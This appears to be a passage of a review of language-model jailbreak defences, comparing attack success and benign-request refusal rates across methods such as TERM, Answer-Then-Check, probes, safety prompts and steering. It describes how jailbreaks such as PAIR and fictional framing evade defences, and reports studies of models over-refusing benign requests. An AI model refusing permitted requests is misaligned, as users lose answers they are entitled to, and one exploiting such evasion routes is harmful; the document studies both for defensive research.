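The defences so far look for harm or refusal in the hidden states. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, monitor how widely the model spreads its attention as it writes. If p₁, …, pₙ are the attention weights on n earlier tokens, the normalised entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n.

H is 0 when all the attention is on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. At one layer, the software averages H over the last part of the prompt to get a baseline, H_base. It then averages H over the most recent tokens at each step t of the answer and computes

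ΔH = H_t − H_base − δ,

where δ is a small margin for normal variation. The software divides ΔH by its typical recent size and converts the result to a number η_t between 0 and 1. It then keeps a running average, C_t = λC_{t−1} + (1 − λ)η_t, where λ controls how long earlier values continue to matter.

TERM adds no refusal direction. Each layer of a language model computes a change R and adds it to the hidden state. At the chosen layer, TERM multiplies this change by

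ω = 1 − βC_t, with a minimum of −1,

for the most recent tokens. With β = 2, for example, C_t = 0.25 would halve the layer's change. C_t = 0.75 would give ω = −0.5, which applies half the change in the opposite direction.

The table compares TERM with AdaSteer, the strongest overall of the seven other defences. AdaSteer adjusts its steering strength for each request. Attack success is an average over seven attacks, and over-refusal is an average of XSTest and OKTest.

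| Model | Attack success: no defence | AdaSteer | TERM | Over-refusal: no defence | AdaSteer | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 14.1% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 7.2% | 6.8% |

Unusually for a defence, TERM made all three models refuse fewer benign requests than they did without it. The gains were less consistent on other models. On Qwen3-1.7B, attack success fell from 55.4% to 13.0%, but on Qwen3-8B it fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%. On Qwen3-14B, over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%.

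The defence also depends on several components. Llama refused 77.8% of benign requests when Dang and colleagues removed the comparison with the prompt, and 83.4% without the running average. When they stopped ω from going below zero, benign requests were safe from refusal, but most attacks succeeded.

Attention can spread out for many reasons, and Dang and colleagues describe C_t as a control signal, not a measure of harm. They chose the layer by how well entropy separated harmful requests from school maths problems, but the two differ in much more than harm. None of the seven attacks fixed the start of the answer. The paper's term "prefill baseline" refers to the model's reading of the prompt. Dang and colleagues leave multi-turn attacks and attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

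### Judging a draft

A disguised request may be easier to recognise from the answer it leads to. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to use a method they call Answer-Then-Check. The model first writes a summary, one to five sentences long, of the answer it would give. It then compares the summary with a set of safety policies, and finally writes either a full answer or a refusal. The software can hide the summary and the comparison from the user.

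For the thief's scene in a novel, the summary would include the fact that the story explains how to shoplift without getting caught. The check could then detect the harm even though the request looked like ordinary fiction. It could not distinguish the shopkeeper from a thief who sends the same question, since both requests would produce the same draft.

The training set contains about 80,000 examples, including more than 29,000 benign requests written in the style of jailbreaks. These should discourage the model from treating role-play or elaborate instructions as signs of harm. For harmful requests, an uncensored model wrote the answers that were summarised. In a second version, reinforcement learning rewards the model for safe drafts, safe answers and helping with benign requests.

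The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns give the average share of unsafe answers across StrongREJECT's plain requests and seven jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, also serves as a rival defence by filtering the original model's answers.

| Version | Unsafe answers (Llama Guard) | Unsafe answers (HarmBench) | PAIR (Llama Guard) | XSTest refusals | General tests |
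|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9% | 34.7% | 73.8% | 6.4% | 61.9% |
| With Llama Guard as a filter | 21.9% | 12.9% | 49.2% | 6.4% | 61.6% |
| Answer-Then-Check | 9.5% | 4.2% | 30.4% | 2.8% | 59.8% |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 57.6% |

Both trained versions stopped more attacks and refused fewer benign questions, but scored a few points lower on tests of maths, coding and general knowledge. Llama Guard supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, so the first column favours the version trained that way, but the HarmBench judge gave a similarly low rate. PAIR, which adapted its attacks to each model, still succeeded about 30% of the time against the version without reinforcement learning.

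The method is supposed to work because the draft exposes harm that the request hides. If rewarding safe drafts teaches the model never to write a harmful one, the model must already have recognised the harm from the request. Cao and colleagues report that drafts from the version trained with this reward are very safe even under attack. This makes the drafts easier to show to users, but it suggests that checking them now contributes less to the defence.

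Drafting adds little time when the request is harmful. An undefended Qwen2.5-7B took 177 seconds on a set of attacked requests and often wrote very long answers. The trained version took 46 seconds because it usually refused briefly. On maths problems, the time rose from 58 to 77 seconds. Another version avoids most of this delay by skipping the draft for ordinary questions.

Cao and colleagues report that the method also does better than the original model against attacks that fix the start of the answer. Such an attack could replace the draft with the attacker's own text, so this protection depends on the model returning to the trained format afterwards.

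A draft also gives the model an alternative to refusing. The training data includes 524 requests about self-harm with supportive answers, because a flat refusal can harm someone in distress. In 70% to 83% of comparisons on 153 such test requests, two judge models chose the trained models' answers over those of the original models with a Llama Guard filter.

### Probes in deployed systems

Companies have also tested probes as part of larger safeguards. Anthropic's earlier system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate models to screen conversations with Claude. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which, unlike XSTest, reflects everyday use.

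*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds linear probes that read the hidden states of the model being protected. Both the probes and the separate classifiers assess the answer as well as the request. The researchers trained the probes on graded scores from a version of Claude Sonnet fine-tuned as a classifier, instead of yes-or-no labels. The best probe stopped attacks almost as well as small separate classifiers, and combining the two worked better and reduced costs.

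The combination helps because a probe and a separate classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers are. Suppose each of two detectors wrongly flags 2% of benign exchanges, and the system blocks an exchange only when both flag it. The system would block 0.04% of benign exchanges if the detectors' errors were independent, and 2% if they always made the same errors. However, requiring both flags lets a harmful exchange through if either detector misses it.

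The researchers set each system's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They chose this rate in advance to make the systems comparable, so it does not measure how often Claude refuses users.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes for detecting misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. Existing probes performed poorly when the input was much longer than the training examples. New designs fixed this, but the probes also needed varied training data to work well across other changes, such as conversations with several turns. The most accurate low-cost system paired probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. Google has since used probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

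## Benign requests that these defences refuse or spoil

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that mistook benign requests for attacks, like a programmer asking how to kill a process or a manager asking how to execute a plan. The defence keeps a list of rules about the formats that successful jailbreaks have used, such as nested role-play. A language model classifies each new request by format, and a match can trigger a refusal.

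With no rules stored, Qwen2.5-7B refused 3.6% of XSTest's 250 benign questions, the same as without the defence. After the system had learned rules from four kinds of attack, the model refused 9.6%, or 15 more questions. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the classifier and not to the growing list of rules, but both contribute, because misclassifying a request has no effect until there is a rule for it to trigger.

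### Words, topics and frames

These defences can refuse or spoil harmless requests that contain words with both a violent and a harmless meaning, such as "kill" and "execute". The same can happen with figures of speech, such as smashing an exam, and with violent verbs applied to harmless objects, such as killing weeds.

Shi and colleagues took ordinary general-knowledge questions and replaced one word in each with a variable named after a harmful word, such as "unethical". They told the model what the variable stood for, so the meaning of the question stayed the same. None of the seven models had refused any of the original questions, but five open models refused 97% to 100% of the altered versions, GPT-3.5 refused 76% and GPT-4 refused 10%. Some jailbreaks also hide words in variables, so the odd format may have contributed to the refusals.

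Other benign requests are about sensitive topics, which no rewording would remove. XSTest includes questions about what armed robbery is and what happened on the Trail of Tears, as well as nonsensical questions about discrimination, such as why white grapes should not have children.

In a third group, a fictional or professional frame makes an alarming request harmless. A theatre company needs a realistic prop knife, a director wants to blow up a fake hospital for a film, and a player wants to build a weapon in Minecraft. Attackers use fictional frames too, so a defence that learns to treat such frames as signs of an attack may refuse more of these requests.

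Röttger and colleagues tested two 2023 models with and without a system prompt that emphasised safety. The table groups XSTest's ten kinds of question under these three causes and counts partial refusals as refusals.

| Cause | Questions | Mistral 7B: no prompt | With prompt | Llama 2 70B: no prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double meaning or harmless target | 75 | 1.3% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 65.3% |
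| Sensitive topic | 125 | 2.4% | 15.2% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Game, film, sport or fictional character | 50 | 0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 90.0% |

On both models, the defences worsened responses most for questions with a frame. Llama 2 usually identified a question as being about a video game and still refused it. On sensitive topics, Mistral's refusals increased only for questions about discrimination, and it still answered every question about definitions, history and public figures.

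### Sixteen defences on one model

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen defences on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the defences' side effects are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. They used GPT-5-mini to judge the answers to XSTest and counted partial refusals as refusals. To test jailbreaks, they applied nine attacks to 50 harmful instructions and checked the verdicts by hand.

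Among these defences, erase-and-check deletes parts of a request and tests what remains, SmoothLLM alters the request at random, and paraphrasing rewrites it. PARDEN asks the model to repeat its own answer, and Aligner has a second model revise the answer. In self-evaluation, a model judges whether the exchange is harmful. SafeProbing looks for signs that the model detects harm as it writes.

The answer score, out of 100, averages ratings of relevance, quality and helpfulness on XSTest's benign questions.

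| Defence | Benign questions refused | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 5.2% | 3.5% | 17.8% | 77.5 |
| SafeDecoding | 6.4% | 4.5% | 17.6% | 75.2 |
| SafeProbing | 6.4% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 74.6 |
| Refusal demonstrations | 7.2% | 2.0% | 20.2% | 76.5 |
| None | 8.0% | 2.5% | 34.0% | 76.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% | 66.6 |
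| Aligner | 16.4% | 23.8% | 4.2% | 44.8 |
| Goal prioritisation | 17.6% | 0% | 6.2% | 63.2 |
| PARDEN | 17.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 38.8 |
| Self-reminder | 22.0% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 75.3 |
| Intention analysis | 32.4% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 69.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 33.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% | 47.0 |
| Erase-and-check | 46.8% | 0% | 21.1% | 56.3 |
| Robust prompt optimisation | 57.2% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 52.7 |
| JBShield | 87.6% | 0% | 3.6% | 32.2 |
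| Robust Aligned | 100% | 0% | 6.7% | 0 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The self-reminder and goal prioritisation stopped about four-fifths of the jailbreaks that had worked without them. Of the 250 benign questions, the model refused 20 with no defence, 55 with the self-reminder and 44 with goal prioritisation.

Self-evaluation refused only 13 benign questions, seven fewer than the undefended model, though that difference may be chance. It also let through nearly three times as many jailbreaks as the self-reminder. On Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model, self-evaluation raised refusals from 2.4% to 4.4%.

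SafeProbing is the exception to the usual trade-off, since it blocked slightly more jailbreaks than the self-reminder without adding refusals. Like the defences in the previous section, it checks for harm while the model is answering, so it can judge the partial answer as well as the request. On Qwen, however, it raised refusals from 2.4% to 7.6% and roughly doubled the response time.

Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned refused every benign question. The settings probably caused this, because nobody would publish or use a defence that normally did so. JBShield's result ranged from 87.6% on Llama to 39.6% on Qwen.

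The safety prompts raised refusals of benign requests less on Qwen, to 4.8% with the self-reminder and 7.2% with goal prioritisation, though intention analysis still raised them to 23.2%. A defence's refusal rate on one model is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

Mia and colleagues also combine security, usefulness and speed into an overall ranking, in which the undefended Llama comes second. But the security part of the ranking uses XSTest's plain harmful requests, which Llama already refuses, and leaves out the nine jailbreaks. These defences therefore gain little in the ranking from blocking the attacks they are meant to stop.

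### Worse answers without a refusal

Goal prioritisation and PARDEN each raised the refusal rate on benign questions from 8.0% to 17.6%, but the average answer score fell by 13 points with goal prioritisation and by 37 with PARDEN. Even if every extra refusal scored zero, the refusals would lower the average by only about 7 points, so both defences must also have made some of the remaining answers worse. The garbled text that circuit breakers produced in some tests is an extreme case of the same problem.

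An average can also hide refusals. With the self-reminder, Llama refused nearly three times as many benign questions, but its answer score fell by less than one point, and the ratings for quality and helpfulness rose slightly. Partial refusals may have scored reasonably well, or the reminder may have improved the answers that Llama did give. A developer who looked only at the answer score would conclude that the self-reminder had little effect on benign questions.

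### Why maths and coding tests miss the cost

*Beyond the Prompt* measures diffusion language models' refusals of both ordinary and alarming questions. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill in many of them on each pass, instead of writing from left to right.

The researchers tested 180 prompts from each of several benchmarks on LLaDA-8B. The first column of results shows the average for nine sets of harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and the second shows the average for maths, coding and science.

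| Defence | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Ordinary questions refused | XSTest's benign questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0% | 12.2% |
| Self-reminder | 28.4% | 0.9% | 20.6% |
| Robust prompt optimisation | 43.5% | 0.2% | 28.3% |
| Probe on the request | 11.3% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| Probe on the blank answer | 11.6% | 0.2% | 20.0% |
| Refuse if either probe flags | 3.7% | 0.6% | 20.0% |
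| ReFuse | 3.3% | 0.7% | 15.6% |

Both kinds of safety text increased refusals on XSTest. Out of 180 questions, the self-reminder led to 15 more refusals (8.3 percentage points) and robust prompt optimisation led to 29 more (16.1 points). Both seem harmless when judged only by the ordinary questions.

Ordinary benchmarks don't detect this because their questions rarely contain a violent verb, a sensitive topic or suspicious framing. As in the earlier log-odds example, a shift towards refusal barely affects requests that the model was almost certain to answer, so adding more geometry problems to the test would not reveal the effect.

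Even when a test includes some benign requests that sound alarming, the overall refusal rate can hide a defence's effect on them. Suppose 2% of a service's benign requests sound alarming, and a defence raises refusals of those by 16 percentage points and changes nothing else. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.32 points, or less than one extra refusal on average in a sample of 180 requests.

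Ordinary tests can still detect excessive refusals when a defence is blunt enough. With robust prompt optimisation, Dream-7B, another diffusion model, refused 11.7% of coding tasks and 58.0% of XSTest prompts, compared with 28.3% of XSTest prompts without a defence. The self-reminder did not increase its XSTest refusals.

ReFuse, the defence that the paper proposes, combines two probes. One reads the hidden states of the request, and the other reads the hidden states at the blank positions before the model has filled in any words. If p₁ and p₂ are their harm scores, the system refuses when

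w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂ ≥ τ.

The researchers choose the weight w and the threshold τ on separate data to balance missed attacks against false refusals. The second probe helps most against an attack that mixes text and blanks in the prompt. That attack succeeded 63.4% of the time against the first probe alone and 6.3% against the second alone. Weighting the scores led to fewer refusals than letting either probe decide, but ReFuse still refused six more XSTest questions than the undefended model. On Dream-7B, it refused 33.3% of XSTest questions, and 13.2% of harmful prompts still succeeded.

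### How many flags are correct

When harmful requests are rare, a gate that wrongly flags only a small share of benign requests can still flag more benign requests than harmful ones. For example, if a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a gate that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 harmful requests and 9,990 benign ones.

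| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Benign | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the gate catches, and f the share of benign requests that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one benign request in every 1,050.

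The errors are also unevenly spread. Suppose that 20,000 of the benign requests in this service sound alarming, and that the gate flags 0.1% of the other 979,000, or 979 requests. The remaining 9,011 false flags are all on the alarming-sounding requests, so the gate flags 45% of them. The overall rate is still 1%, but the gate constantly flags requests from novelists, security staff and others who regularly write about such subjects.

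If a flag triggers a refusal, nearly 10,000 people with benign requests go without an answer. If it instead sends the request to a slower, more accurate check, most of them may notice only a delay. A second check that cleared 90% of the benign flags and kept 95% of the harmful ones would refuse about 1,000 benign requests and 900 harmful ones.

### Deciding whether the cost is acceptable

Undefended models also refuse benign requests, so a defence is responsible only for the increase. Llama refused 8.0% of XSTest before Mia and colleagues added the self-reminder and 22% afterwards, an increase of 14 percentage points. Readers cannot calculate this increase when a paper reports only the final rate. The final rate still matters to users, because a refusal affects them the same way whether the model or the defence caused it.

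XSTest's benign questions were also chosen to cause trouble, so a 14-point increase there does not mean that another 14% of everyday requests fail.

Some operators may reasonably accept more refusals in return for better protection. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, score a defence as

λ × attack success rate + (1 − λ) × over-refusal rate,

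where a lower score is better. They suggest setting λ between 0.7 and 0.9 for services such as health care, finance and products for children, 0.5 for general assistants, and 0.3 to 0.5 for coding and creative tools.

With the Llama results above, the self-reminder scores better than no defence when λ is above about 0.34. It would therefore suit a general assistant, but perhaps not a tool for novelists. However, the formula compares percentages from two test sets and does not account for how many real requests are harmful or how much damage each kind of error does. A high λ may also be wrong for health care, because patients and nurses have good reasons to ask about overdoses and refusing them could cause harm.

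### Training that spares borderline requests

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to reduce over-refusal during safety training. They trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary benign ones, then tested the probes on benign requests from OR-Bench that models tend to refuse. The probes classified most of them as malicious, so training that moves the hidden states of malicious requests is likely to affect these benign requests too.

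Their method changes the circuit-breaker loss, which pushes the hidden states of harmful examples away from their original directions. Circuit breakers treat all harmful examples equally. The new method gives example i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−cᵢ/T) / [exp(−c₁/T) + exp(−c₂/T) + …],

where cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the example's hidden state and the average for over-refused requests, and T controls how unequal the weights are. With two examples whose similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, and T = 0.5, the weights are 0.23 and 0.77. Training concentrates on the harmful example that looks less like a benign one.

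In the training data, the researchers also put each refusal after the opening of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to refuse with more context than the request alone.

The table shows average rates over several jailbreak tests and three over-refusal tests.

| Model | Attack success: original | Circuit breakers | New method | Over-refusal: original | Circuit breakers | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
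| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 40.3% | 45.2% | 25.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% | 16.9% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 15.6% | 14.8% |

On Llama, the method reduced both kinds of error. On Mistral, it increased over-refusal, but by much less than circuit breakers did. Qwen hardly changed with either method.

The 1,000 over-refused requests used in training came from OR-Bench, whose hard subset was also one of the tests, so the result on that test could overstate the improvement. Llama's refusals also fell on FalseReject, a separate test set, from 44.4% to 24.8%, but rose on a third set, PHTest, from 11.3% to 12.3%.

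The weighting is risky because it gives the least weight to harmful requests that resemble benign ones, which are the kind attackers try to write. On Llama, PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language, succeeded 12.1% of the time before training and 12.6% after, so the method gave no protection against it.

### Steering towards compliance

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and push it away from refusal while it runs. Shi and colleagues do this with a safety prompt. Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding, computes the model's scores for the next token with the prompt (y) and without it (y′), and then uses

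y − α(y − y′).

If the safety prompt makes "Sorry" more likely, the formula makes it less likely. At α = 1 it cancels the prompt's effect, and above 1 it makes "Sorry" less likely than it would be without the prompt. Shi and colleagues report that this reduced refusals by 20% on average, with almost no effect on safety.

Whether a model stays safe after steering depends on which harmful requests researchers test. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the steered models on plain harmful requests, then on the same kind of request preceded by a jailbreak, using 25 jailbreaks and 100 requests.

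One of the methods, partial orthogonalisation, tries to protect genuine refusals. It computes a direction f that separates over-refused requests from ordinary ones, and a direction t that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones. It then removes the part of f that lies along t:

v = f − (f·t / ‖t‖²) t.

The software removes each hidden state's component along v, which should reduce false refusals without affecting correct ones. In the table, "safe" means that Llama Guard 2 did not classify the answer as harmful.

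| Model | OR-Bench answered: before | After | Safe answers, plain harmful requests: before | After | Safe answers, jailbreaks: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 100% | 97% | 94% | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 87% | 88% | 93% | 60% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 92% | 95% | 96% | 92% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% | 55% | 92% | 96% | 60% | 50% |

The four models answered many more benign requests and remained about as safe on plain harmful ones, but their safety against jailbreaks fell by 9 to 25 percentage points. The other methods also weakened every model's resistance to jailbreaks, even though Goyal and Daumé had included refusals of harmful requests in the data used to fit them. Scores for general knowledge and maths mostly did not change significantly, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

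Jailbroken requests had hidden states much closer to those of harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above 4, and steering subtracts 1 from every score. These scores are invented:

| Request | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop knife for a play | 4.5 | 3.5 | now answered |
| Plain request for a bomb recipe | 7 | 6 | still refused |
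| The same request inside a jailbreak | 4.4 | 3.4 | now answered |

A developer who tested only the first two requests would think the steering worked perfectly. Goyal and Daumé suggest including jailbreaks when fitting the vector or choosing its strength, but warn that this may not protect against new jailbreaks.
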